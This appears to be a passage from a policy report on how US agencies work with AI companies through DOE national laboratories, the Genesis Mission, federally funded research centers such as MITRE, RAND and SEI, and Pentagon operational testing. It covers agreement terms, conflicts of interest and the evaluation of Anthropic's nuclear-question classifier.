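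That displeasure may matter because one of the task force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. Companies may take deadlines more seriously when they come from someone with that much influence over their government sales. But a company could also struggle to tell whether the task force is judging its safety controls or its willingness to accept the Pentagon's terms.

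One clear advantage of the accord over CAISI's agreements is that the White House has published dates that anyone can check. By early January, outsiders should be able to ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor and whom it chose. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration has also considered giving the commitments legal force. A binding version would need to specify what the auditors may examine and who receives their findings, since a legal duty to hire an auditor would achieve little if the company could still decide both.

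## AI companies at the Energy Department's national laboratories

The Department of Energy's (DOE) national laboratories have much closer ties to the AI industry than CAISI does. They run AI companies' models on government supercomputers, share new machines with chipmakers, and help developers stop their products from giving dangerous answers. A company can work with the same laboratory in several of these ways at once, and official announcements often leave the legal form of each agreement unclear.

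### Who runs a laboratory and who approves its agreements

The government owns most of the 17 national laboratories, but contractors run 16 of them as FFRDCs. UT-Battelle, for example, manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee for DOE. An AI company that wants to work with Oak Ridge's scientists would normally sign an agreement with UT-Battelle, and DOE would have to approve it.

Berkeley Lab, in California, follows a typical procedure for CRADAs, in which its contract officers negotiate with the partner and then send DOE the agreement and a joint work statement. A 2016 internal DOE order, *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*, required a DOE contracting officer to approve both documents. The order also required the work to benefit the laboratory's mission and the partner to take part in the research, so a company could not get a CRADA just by giving money or equipment.

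The Department of Energy issued a new version of *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* in August 2026. It lets companies and other partners contribute to a project with money they received from federal sources, if the terms of that funding allow it.

### Who answers if the work goes wrong

The best public evidence on responsibility comes from model contracts that the Department of Energy (DOE) posted in July 2026 for the Genesis Mission, its national program for AI in science. *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) sets out up to three agreements for a company that works with a laboratory. The company signs an other transaction agreement with DOE, then a "bridge agreement" with the laboratory's contractor under the same statute as a CRADA, and often a data use agreement. DOE funds the laboratory directly, and no money passes between the laboratory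 and the company.

| Problem | What the sample terms provide |
|---|---|
| A product that comes out of the work injures someone or damages property | The company pays, except where the contractor or the government was at fault |
| A model gives wrong answers | Nobody guarantees accuracy, and each side is responsible for how it uses the output |
| The company breaks safety or security rules at the laboratory | The contractor can order it to stop work there |
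| The company misses a milestone | DOE can withhold payment or end the agreement |
| The company and the laboratory disagree | They negotiate, then go to mediation |
| The company and DOE disagree | DOE's agreements officer decides, and a senior DOE official hears some appeals |

It is reasonable not to guarantee research results, since nobody knows in advance whether a new model will work. The risk arises if a laboratory later relies on the model for engineering or safety decisions. The sample terms forbid both sides from making safety-critical claims about a model without "appropriate validation and approvals", but do not specify who should validate the model.

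These terms are stricter than the rules for defense prototype agreements in two respects. GAO and DOE's inspector general can examine the company's records of the work, with no $5 million threshold and no exception for newcomers. The company must also keep a conflict-of-interest policy, tell DOE about any organizational conflict, and agree with DOE on a plan to deal with it. DIU's standing solicitation for companies like Scale AI has no such clause. Negotiators can change these sample terms, so a signed agreement may be weaker or stronger.

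### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, announced in January 2025 that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* adds that the company would work with Microsoft and that scientists at two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the system. Los Alamos says that it moved Venado to a classified network and that by late August the machine was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model.

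This arrangement lets weapons scientists put secret material into a commercial model without sending it to a company's data center. OpenAI's model weights are presumably stored on a machine the laboratory controls, which is an unusual degree of trust because leading developers guard their weights closely. Hosting the weights does not by itself give scientists the right to examine or modify them.

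OpenAI called the deal an "agreement" and Los Alamos called it a "partnership", but neither word identifies a legal instrument. Under a CRADA, the laboratory could not have paid OpenAI. If the laboratory bought a license instead, OpenAI was an ordinary supplier. The memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with DOE in December 2025 cannot have been the original basis for the deal, because OpenAI's models had already been on Venado for months.

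According to OpenAI, scientists at the national laboratories also try its models on problems from their own fields and give the company structured feedback for future systems. This feedback is valuable to both sides because few people outside the weapons laboratories could judge an answer about how a warhead ages. But the feedback goes to a supplier, and a commander or member of Congress who wants to know how often the model gets such questions wrong needs error rates. News that the model is running on a classified network does not include those rates.

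### Anthropic's classifier for nuclear questions

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, spent about a year testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge. It used the results to list warning signs in conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). With help from NNSA and the national laboratories, Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that labels nuclear conversations as harmless or concerning.

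Testing the classifier was awkward because NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they used artificial questions. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test included more than 300 questions and that NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly.

According to Anthropic, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all questions correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the questions were dangerous and about 80 were harmless. That is a small sample for measuring false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless questions would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in five.

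False alarms matter more in real use, where nearly every question is harmless. Suppose one in 10,000 nuclear conversations is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. In a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones from people such as students and engineers. Reviewers would read more than 100 harmless conversations for every dangerous one.

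Artificial questions may be easier to classify than real ones. Axios reports that Anthropic used the same set of prompts to train the classifier and to test it. If the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the results would overstate how well the classifier handles new kinds of evasion. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the classifier is running on Claude traffic and that early data suggests it works well there. Error rates from real conversations would be much stronger evidence.

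The project is still a good example of what only the government can contribute. A company cannot lawfully collect weapons secrets to learn which innocent-looking questions are cause for concern, even if it hires physicists. NNSA could use its knowledge of those secrets without disclosing them. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that its competitors could build similar safeguards with NNSA.

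Anthropic calls the work a "public-private partnership", which could describe a CRADA, a memorandum or something else. The legal form matters less here than at Los Alamos, because NNSA was advising on a safeguard for Anthropic's own customers, and Anthropic decides how to use it. Anthropic also has to deal with the consequences first if the classifier misses a dangerous conversation.

### Supercomputers that companies help pay for

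On October 27, 2025, DOE announced two supercomputers for Oak Ridge that use AMD's chips, and it acquired them in different ways. Discovery, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) will build, came from a competitive procurement and should arrive in 2028. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) presents Lux as the result of a new kind of partnership, in which both sides invest and share computing power. DOE planned to have Lux running in early 2026.

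Under the new model, companies supply the equipment and capital, DOE hosts the machines, and both sides use them. A DOE official told Reuters that the department wanted many more such deals (Cherney 2025, *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership*). Argonne National Laboratory has since announced a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. The laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes one system with 10,000 Nvidia processors and another with 100,000, which would be the largest AI supercomputer at any DOE laboratory. Oracle also agreed to give DOE immediate access to other AI computing.

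DOE uses the model mainly because it expects to set up supercomputers in months instead of years. That is a strong argument because AI chips improve every year, and a machine that DOE orders today for 2028 could arrive with chips older than the best on the market.

The legal basis of Lux is less clear than that of Discovery. AMD says it developed Lux with Oak Ridge, Oracle and HPE, which could meet the collaboration requirement in DOE's 2016 order on CRADAs. Supplying equipment in return for computing time would not have met it alone. DOE might instead have used another kind of agreement, since "partnership model" is not a legal category.

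It is also hard to judge how good a deal the government got. DOE and AMD put the combined public and private investment in both machines at about $1 billion, but that figure does not show how much public money went into Lux. Suppose a company pays $300 million of a machine's $400 million price and takes half of the computing time. The government pays only a quarter of the price for the other half, but if it also spends $200 million on power, buildings and staff, the two sides have paid the same. The value of the government's half then depends on practical terms, such as whose work runs first when both want the whole machine.

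Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) cites the partners' record, including their work on Frontier, the first supercomputer to reach a billion billion calculations per second. DOE did not describe Lux as the winner of a competition. A good record is a sensible reason to trust a supplier with an urgent project, but relying on it will keep favoring the same few companies.

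### What the Genesis Mission order requires

President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. DOE leads it and aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs DOE to build a platform that combines government supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. It tells the energy secretary to work with outside partners through CRADAs, agreements to use laboratory facilities, or "other appropriate arrangements". For those partnerships, the secretary must:

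- develop standard agreements for joint research, data use and model sharing
- set policies on who owns, licenses and sells the results, including inventions from experiments that an AI directed
- apply uniform security rules to outsiders who use federal data, models and computers, covering classified information, privacy and export controls
- vet users and collaborators to the highest standards

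The order sets deadlines for much of the other work but none for these four tasks. It also does not require DOE to choose partners by competition, manage their conflicts of interest or have anyone outside a partnership test the models. Other laws and DOE's own rules may require these things in particular cases. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that an executive order cannot provide new money or legal authority. DOE therefore had to build the program from agreements it could already sign.

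### The first 24 partners

On December 18, 2025, the Department of Energy announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Palantir among the signatories, along with startups such as Periodic Labs.

The signatories had either answered a DOE request for information or already had related projects with DOE or its laboratories. DOE did not hold a competition, and did not need one for a memorandum that commits little. It also kept its requests open into January 2026 so that others could respond. According to FedScoop, the startup Radical AI had no active project with DOE and negotiated changes to its memorandum, so newcomers could sign and the 24 documents are not identical. The danger is that a memorandum gives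 a company early meetings and familiarity with DOE's plans, which could help it when substantial funding becomes available.

DOE promised that any products for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should not depend on one company's chips. If DOE keeps that promise, it will have less trouble changing suppliers later.

### From memoranda to funded projects

| 2026 | What happened |
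|---|---|
| February | DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium as a single point of contact for partners |
| July | DOE reported more than $800 million in partner commitments and selected its first projects |
| October | The White House announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 partners, and DOE brought the first-year total to 297 projects |
| November | Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary in charge, reviewed the first year |

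The nonprofit RTI International manages the consortium through its TechWerx program under a "partnership intermediary agreement", which lets an outside organization connect DOE with companies. By July the members included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, according to DOE. More than a dozen federal agencies have joined the wider mission. Japan became its first international partner in a deal that DOE values at $1 billion in *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*.

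Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia promised $1 billion of the October commitments, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic also contributed, seven months after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its technology.

The companies' stated $2.4 billion is about eight times the $293 million that DOE offered in its main Genesis funding competition. The comparison overstates their contribution, because a credit for computing time probably costs the supplier less than its stated value, especially if the machines would otherwise be idle. Credits also bring the companies customers, because a research team that spends two years building its software around one company's tools may have to start paying for them or rebuild the software when the credits run out.

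Large teams in that competition had to include a private-sector partner to apply, while small teams were only encouraged to find one. Requiring a partner helps research reach the market, but it also gives companies a say in which large projects go ahead. Companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in the first 278 team awards.

Some scientists worry about funding. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

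### Who owns a model trained at a laboratory

DOE's sample agreements give negotiators three options for who owns a model that a company and a laboratory adapt together. The side that did the training can own the new weights, both sides can own them jointly, or the laboratory can own the architecture and training code while the company owns the task-specific weights.

Under each choice, the laboratory still depends on the original model if the company owns it. The sample lets the laboratory use the company's earlier technology only for the project. A laboratory could own an improved version of a model and still need a separate license from the company to keep running it after the project ends. Officials would get a better price for that license if they negotiated it before the project began.

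Under the data terms, neither side may upload protected or sensitive data to a generative AI service unless the owner approves and the service cannot train on it. The parties must also keep training logs detailed enough to reproduce their results and support a safety audit. They can keep project data and models confidential for five years. For two years after the project, one version of the license also bars DOE from distributing non-public results to anyone outside the government except its contractors, giving the company a head start in selling those results.

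For models that could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, the sample requires adversarial testing and a safety assessment before release. The partners do this testing themselves. They may publish benchmark results only after both have reviewed them, so a company would see a bad score before it was published and could try to delay publication.

### Host, customer, partner and evaluator

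The case for letting the laboratories work this closely with AI companies is strong. The laboratories have classified data, unusual experimental equipment and scientists who can recognize when a plausible answer is wrong. Scientists who use a model every day will find faults that a short test would miss. Gil has argued that DOE needs "creative partnership mechanisms", according to FedScoop. Ordinary procurement could easily take a year, and by then a newer model could have replaced the one DOE wanted to buy.

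The same closeness makes it harder for a laboratory to judge AI companies' products independently. Los Alamos hosts and uses OpenAI's models, and scientists in the laboratory system help OpenAI improve them. If DOE asked Los Alamos whether those models were safe enough for a new task, its scientists would be assessing a tool their own research depended on. Even if they were honest, they might more easily excuse a fault they had learned to work around. A laboratory that shares a supercomputer with a chipmaker has a similar reason to avoid a public dispute with that company.

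The consortium adds to the problem. One of its working groups, which the Department of Energy (DOE) describes as "member-driven", works on developing and validating AI models. Companies know a lot about validation and should take part. But they sell the models that the laboratories will validate, so DOE should not let them decide which tests count.

DOE can easily reduce this conflict because it has 17 laboratories. It could have one laboratory host a model and ask another, with no computing deal or joint project with the company, to test it. For OpenAI's models, the tester would have to come from outside the three weapons laboratories, since they all share Venado. The tester would also need staff with the right clearances, which narrows the choice for nuclear questions, and a promise that it could report to DOE without the company's approval.

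In April 2026 Senator Warren raised concerns about one part of DOE's dependence on its partners when she wrote to the energy and defense secretaries about Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD. SchedMD develops Slurm, software that assigns jobs to processors on many supercomputers. In the press release from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she warned that Nvidia could use its control of both chips and software to "box out competitors". She wrote in the letter that Nvidia's chips power more than 76 percent of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and warned that the company's commitment to keep Slurm free might not cover every future feature. Six months later, Nvidia became the largest contributor to the Genesis consortium.

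Warren's letter was about an acquisition, not how DOE chose its partners. The Genesis order requires DOE to report to the president every year on the "scope and outcomes" of its partnerships, with the first report due by November 24, 2026. The order does not require DOE to publish these reports, send them to Congress or explain why it chose one company over another.

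## MITRE, RAND and the Software Engineering Institute as advisers on AI

Like most of the Energy Department's laboratories, MITRE, RAND and the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) work through federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), but agencies mainly want advice from these three on what to buy, how to test it and what could go wrong. None of them relies on selling AI models for its income, but all three depend heavily on federal money. The rules for FFRDCs do a lot to separate them from commercial interests, but much less to address their dependence on the agencies that pay them.

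MITRE and RAND are nonprofit corporations that run several centers and also do work outside them. SEI is a single center at Carnegie Mellon University. The spending totals below are sums of the figures that Gallo lists for each center.

| Organization | FFRDCs | Sponsors | Federally funded research spending at the centers, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | 6 | Defense, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation, NIST, and one center shared by Treasury, Veterans Affairs and Social Security | $2.4 billion |
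| RAND | 4 | Defense (3 centers) and Homeland Security | $235 million |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 1 (SEI) | Defense | $147 million |

### What the rules require of a center

The FAR's rules on these centers are changing. On July 24, 2025, the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, posted a plain-language replacement for section 35.017 (*New Model Deviation Text Posted*, 2025). DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026) has required defense contracting officers to use the new text since February 1, 2026. Virtually all agencies have adopted replacement texts of this kind, according to a law firm's alert, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The council proposed permanent rules in September 2026 but gave no date for finishing them.

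The rewritten FAR Part 35 keeps the duties of independence, freedom from conflicts and full disclosure to the sponsor. It also makes the ban on using special access to compete firmer. The FAR Council's comparison of the two versions, *Part 35* (2025), shows that the old text called such competition contrary to "the Government's intent", while the new text says that centers "must not" do it. The sponsoring agreement must also stop a center from competing for federal contracts, other than a contract to run an FFRDC. The old wording covered only responses to a formal request for proposals.

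A center must disclose its conflicts of interest to its sponsor, but the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* does not require anyone to publish them. It does require sponsors to give the National Science Foundation their sponsoring agreements and funding data on request.

The Department of Defense has stricter rules for its ten centers in Instruction 5000.77, which DoD (2018) last amended in 2019. It needs them because FFRDC staff can help officials plan purchases and choose suppliers, although officials must make the decisions. An organization that runs a defense center must:

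- report any conflict of interest to the sponsor as soon as it finds one
- send the sponsor a yearly list of conflicts and how it dealt with them
- audit its own compliance
- train staff on ethics every year

Executives, trustees, consultants and others who can influence findings normally file a yearly statement of their financial interests. It must list any holding above $15,000 in a single company, except diversified mutual funds. The organization can instead check for conflicts task by task. A separate rule bars defense funding for a center if a member of its board also sits on the board of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the Defense Department has approved a conflict policy for the center's board members.

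These rules would cover an engineer who arrived from an AI company with $2 million in shares. They do less about moves in the other direction, because the instruction's section on conflicts sets no waiting period for a researcher who wants to join a company after testing its product. The hope of a much better-paid job could influence a report as much as shares could.

### What the parent organization can do

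The FAR lets a center's parent compete for other federal work, but the Department of Defense restricts this. A parent's outside work may not duplicate what its center does, draw on information available only through the center, or make the center look biased. Parents can work for governments and nonprofits, but normally not for companies. The sponsor can grant an exception if the work is not exclusive to one company and benefits the center's mission. MITRE and RAND both run defense centers, so these limits also apply to their work for civilian agencies and private clients.

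Universities get an exemption, to protect academic freedom. Carnegie Mellon can do research outside SEI for AI companies without disclosing it to the Pentagon. If that work conflicted with SEI's public purpose, the department could close the center, but that step is so drastic that officials would probably tolerate a good deal first. SEI can also compete for some research and technology-transfer programs, under an exception for three defense laboratories.

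A defense center must get its sponsor's approval before planning technology transfer with industry, and must avoid conflicts of interest in doing so. These rules let SEI learn from AI companies, as it must to stay current, without partnering with them on a product.

### Caps on staff time and five-year reviews

Congress limits how many staff years of work the Pentagon can give its centers each year. A staff year is nominally 1,810 hours of paid technical work. DoD's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*, an undated web page, gives a ceiling of 6,053 staff years, of which the five study centers, including RAND's three defense centers, can use 1,148. MITRE's defense center and SEI draw on the rest.

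The cap makes officials decide which work matters most and limits the centers' growth. But demand far exceeds supply, and defense officials told GAO in 2018 that they had to postpone some work to later years. The cap does not apply to companies, so an official who wants an AI model tested this year may find it easier to hire a commercial tester than to get SEI's time, even if the company has more conflicts of interest.

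A sponsor can renew a center's agreement for up to five years, but first it must review whether it still needs the center and whether anyone else could do the work just as well. The review also covers costs, quality and the center's ability to stay objective. For defense centers, the sponsor must explain why it rejected each alternative, report any criticism from the offices that used the center, and send the results to the under secretary for research and engineering at least 90 days before a new contract. After a review, the sponsor can recommend closing the center or holding a competition to run it.

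### MITRE's AI centers with NIST

In December 2025 NIST announced $20 million for two AI centers that MITRE would operate, one to help American manufacturers become more productive and the other to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. NIST wanted MITRE to develop and evaluate AI tools, including agents, for both purposes.

The two AI centers are not separate FFRDCs. NIST sponsors only one FFRDC, the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which MITRE also runs and which spent $23.6 million in federal research money in fiscal 2024. NIST described the AI centers as an expansion of its work with MITRE, but it is unclear from that description whether the FFRDC or another part of MITRE is responsible for them.

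Whether the cybersecurity center or another part of MITRE does the work would affect which rules apply. Any work an agency places with an FFRDC must fit the center's mission or special competency. Defending infrastructure from hackers clearly fits a cybersecurity center, but raising factory output fits less well. If another part of MITRE does the work, NIST would have needed a different legal basis for choosing it, and the FAR's duties of independence and disclosure would not apply directly. MITRE would still have to obey the Pentagon's limits on parent organizations.

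### RAND's research on frontier AI risks

Some of RAND's best-known AI research comes from outside its FFRDCs. In January 2024 a team led by Christopher Mouton, in RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, published an experiment on whether language models would help someone plan a biological attack. Small groups of researchers played the attackers, some with a language model and the internet, and others with only the internet. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores.

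Because the study had control groups, it is better evidence than a list of alarming chatbot answers. But it tested models from 2023, so its result is of almost no use for judging the much more capable ones that agencies now buy. RAND paid for the study with gifts and its own income. Because no agency paid for it, no official had to respond to the findings.

Gifts let RAND study a risk before an agency is ready to fund the work, but they expose RAND to donors' interests. In 2023 RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had invested in Anthropic. RAND's chief executive at the time, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. He left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

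These ties are a reason for disclosure, but they don't prove bias. Open Philanthropy had long worried about catastrophic risks from AI, yet the biology experiment's results were less alarming than a donor with that view might have expected. RAND states in its publications that donors have no influence over its findings, but a funder can still affect what RAND studies by choosing which questions to pay for.

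The funding became a political issue when NIST was setting up its AI Safety Institute. In December 2023 leaders of both parties on the House science committee wrote to NIST about its plans to pay outside groups for AI safety research. They objected that NIST had not announced a competition, and that much research in the field was secretive or impossible to reproduce. Press reports identified RAND as an intended partner. NIST replied that it had made no decision and was considering a competitive process. This addressed the complaint about procedure but not the one about quality. NIST could have addressed that by requiring outside review and published methods.

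### The Software Engineering Institute and calibrated trust

SEI's work on military AI is closest to what an agency needs before it deploys a system. In 2023 SEI, working as an FFRDC, set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation with its sponsor, the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. The office wanted methods for testing whether people trust an AI system about as much as it deserves.

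Suppose a targeting aid is right 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 70 percent in fog. An average score or a test without operators would hide the difference. A test of calibrated trust would check whether operators accept fewer of the aid's suggestions in fog. If they don't, the system could be dangerous even though its engineers have described its accuracy correctly.

In 2025 the center published a guidebook on developing and testing autonomous weapons. Officials and members of Congress can use it as a public standard and ask a supplier which of the guidebook's tests were skipped. Beyond that, the guidebook helps only if program offices follow it, and its publication does not show how many have.

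### Dependence on the sponsor

A commercial stake, like Scale AI's in Thunderforge, gives an adviser a reason to favor a product, while dependence on a sponsor can tempt an adviser not to say that the sponsor's favorite program is failing. The Pentagon's definition of an organizational conflict is broad enough to cover this second problem, since it includes interests that arise through "a client". But the detailed rules mostly cover outside shareholdings, companies and other customers. They require a center to report its conflicts to the sponsor, which is of little use if the pressure comes from the sponsor.

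The sponsor of a defense center approves every task before it goes on contract, and the sponsoring agreement sets out how the center's work is reviewed before publication. Each year the sponsor grades the center on at least technical quality, responsiveness, value and timeliness. DoD requires the sponsor to assess independence only in the comprehensive review, which may be five years away.

Under the instruction, the under secretary for research and engineering is both the primary sponsor of SEI and MITRE's defense center and the official who approves the review. Emil Michael, the current under secretary, wrote the memo against Anthropic. If SEI found that Claude was the safest model for some military task, it would have to report this to an office that had argued for excluding Claude. There is no public evidence that Michael or his staff have pressed either center to change a finding, but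 under the rules the centers would have nobody else to turn to if they did.

Long agreements offer centers some protection, because a center with four years left on its agreement can survive an unwelcome report more easily than a consultant hoping for another contract next month. Sponsors also have a reason to want honest advice, since a failed system will embarrass them more than a critical study. Defense centers can also do some independent research that the sponsor knows about but does not direct, so they can examine an awkward question before anyone orders a study.

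When a center evaluates a program that its own sponsor strongly supports, the department could have a center with a different sponsor check the work, which would help more than another disclosure form. RAND's Army and Air Force centers, for example, do not answer to the research and engineering office for their daily work, although that office still approves their reviews.

### What GAO found

GAO's audits suggest that the centers' conflict-of-interest rules are sounder than the government's knowledge of the centers' performance. In 2019 GAO found that all five of the Pentagon's study centers, three of which RAND runs, had conflict-of-interest policies and practices in line with the FAR and the department's guidance. The audit did not cover MITRE or SEI, and following the rules does not guarantee good advice about AI.

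In 2022 GAO found that the research and engineering office, which oversees all ten defense centers, did not have yearly access to information on their performance and effectiveness. Part of the reason is that, although sponsors assess their centers every year, the yearly data the instruction requires them to send to the office covers staff time and money. Officials there could therefore know how many hours SEI had worked without knowing whether its advice was good.

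GAO recommended that the department require sponsors to share performance information every year. In May 2026 Gallo still listed this among the changes Congress could order, which suggests the department had not made it.

The Department of Homeland Security gets advice from both MITRE and RAND through its own research centers. GAO reported in 2024 that the office managing these centers used incomplete survey data from the people who commissioned the work, without understanding the risks of doing so. The office also analyzed the ratings more thoroughly than the written comments. This could be a serious weakness for AI projects, because a user might rate a report highly for clarity but comment that the recommended software never worked. The department's check for overlapping research also risked missing some projects, so two offices could pay for similar studies.

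### The dispute over work without competition

Federal law lets agencies give work to an FFRDC without competition to maintain an essential research or engineering capability. Companies have complained about this for decades. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, argues that private firms are now at least as good as the centers at systems engineering. It also says that a 2009 law weakened the main reason for preferring an FFRDC by encouraging the growth of engineering firms without conflicts of interest. In 1997, a Pentagon advisory board concluded that the lack of competition for much of the centers' work was unjustified.

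The complaint applies more to MITRE than to SEI because MITRE's defense center does systems engineering, which many firms sell. SEI is a research laboratory, and the trade association itself accepts that FFRDCs have laboratories and test facilities that companies lack. Congress has also worried that technical advisers could gain an unfair advantage from noncompetitive orders, and in 2015 it told the Pentagon to review its policies on the subject.

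In 2016 the Defense Business Board, another Pentagon advisory group, said that companies could provide most of the technical services once available only from FFRDCs, but that agencies still had good reasons to use the centers for some work. That work may require access to several competitors' confidential information, or knowledge of why an earlier program failed.

Testing AI models is a good example of such work. To compare Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT properly, a tester might need details that each developer would hide from the other three. A commercial tester that also sells data to one of them will have trouble getting those details. The case for an FFRDC is much weaker for routine tasks, such as installing a chatbot or training staff to use it, because many firms could do them without special access.

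Agencies can also open the contract to run a center to competition while assigning the center's tasks without competition. The Energy Department has done this with several laboratories. In 2009 it estimated that each competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million, and it found that most new contractors had performed no better than the old ones. That is a reason to hold a competition when a center's work is poor or its mission changes, rather than just because five years have passed.

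### The proposal for a national AI laboratory

Nearly two fifths of the recommendations in the administration's AI Action Plan involve the Commerce Department, but it has only one small FFRDC. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a second. CAISI would oversee the laboratory, which would develop better ways to measure AI models, test them for security flaws, help write international standards, and advise on export controls.

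The proposal describes a laboratory at two sizes. A prototype with a few dozen researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The full laboratory would be closer in size to SEI, which the proposal puts at about 700 staff and $130 million a year. Neither would train frontier models, which is far more expensive than testing existing ones.

Existing centers leave a gap because SEI concentrates on defense, NIST's FFRDC on cybersecurity, and the Energy Department's laboratories largely on using AI for science. Commerce could widen the mission of the NIST center, but the FAR requires the same main steps for changing a center's basic purpose as for creating a new one. The sponsor must show that existing sources can't meet the need, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead, and have enough expertise to judge the center's work. CAISI could supply that expertise if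 it didn't lose too many of its specialists to the new center.

The argument that an FFRDC's freedom over hiring and pay would attract enough experts is only partly convincing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, AI companies often pay people with new doctorates twice the federal salary cap and senior researchers five times the cap, which is just under $200,000 for most federal staff. SEI's budget is about $186,000 per person, and that has to cover computers, buildings and travel as well as pay. A laboratory with a similar budget per person could not match the companies' salaries for more than a few people. It would have to attract the rest with public service and the freedom to publish, which the proposal also emphasizes.

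Researchers' shares in AI companies also complicate government employment, as the proposal notes. Moving the job to an FFRDC could make hiring easier, but the researcher would still have a financial interest in the test results. The Pentagon's $15,000 disclosure rule would not automatically cover a Commerce laboratory, so Commerce would have to write its own rule and decide when a researcher must sell shares or stay out of a test.

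Like CAISI, the laboratory would test American AI for a department that also promotes it. Before the laboratory opened, the sponsoring agreement could address this by letting it publish test results without approval from the officials who promote exports.

The pace of AI development is a reason to start with the prototype. Commerce took 17 months to go from its first notice for the cybersecurity FFRDC to a contract with MITRE, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. Congress could fund a small laboratory more easily and judge its first tests before paying for 700 people, though the laboratory would not necessarily open sooner. It would need early access to models from the start, but FFRDC status does not oblige developers to share unreleased models, so it would still rely on voluntary agreements like those CAISI has now.

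## The Pentagon's independent test office and the purchase of AI testing tools

Research centers such as SEI can advise the Pentagon on how to test AI, but a separate office, that of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether new weapons are ready for combat. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals such as the M16 rifle's failures in Vietnam. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress, so the officials who run weapon programs have no say over the findings. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. Ten months later, the department began looking for a company to sell it a tool for testing AI.

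### Demonstrations, program tests and operational tests

In a demonstration, the supplier usually picks the task, prepares the data and has its own experts run the product. Officials can learn whether the product is worth pursuing, but little about how it fails.

The office that manages a purchase then runs developmental tests, in which engineers check the product against its requirements and get the supplier to fix any problems they find. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers this stage for AI. The supplier's engineers often take part, since they have to make the repairs. But the program's managers want the program to survive, so they are poorly placed to make the final judgment on the product.

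In an operational test, people similar to the eventual users try to do their real jobs with the product. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires trained operators, a version that represents what the military will field, and realistic conditions, including cyberattacks where relevant. The service or agency designates a test organization to run the test. To test Thunderforge, a command's planners might use the software in a simulated crisis while experienced officers judge the resulting plans.

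Under the instruction, operational testers are to use as much of the supplier's and the program's data as they can, once they have checked that it is good enough. This saves time and money, but a test's independence then depends largely on who decides which data is good enough.

For AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds a rule that testers keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. This set contains realistic scenarios and examples unlike those in the training data. Developers and testers also share a separate set so that they measure the model the same way. A model that does well on the shared set and badly on the hidden one has probably learned to handle the shared data without learning the task itself.

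### Testing duties under an other transaction agreement

An other transaction agreement does not by itself remove any of these duties. Whether the instruction applies to a system depends on how the department acquires it. The instruction covers every pathway in the department's acquisition system and some programs outside the usual pathways, and it makes no exception for agreements outside the FAR.

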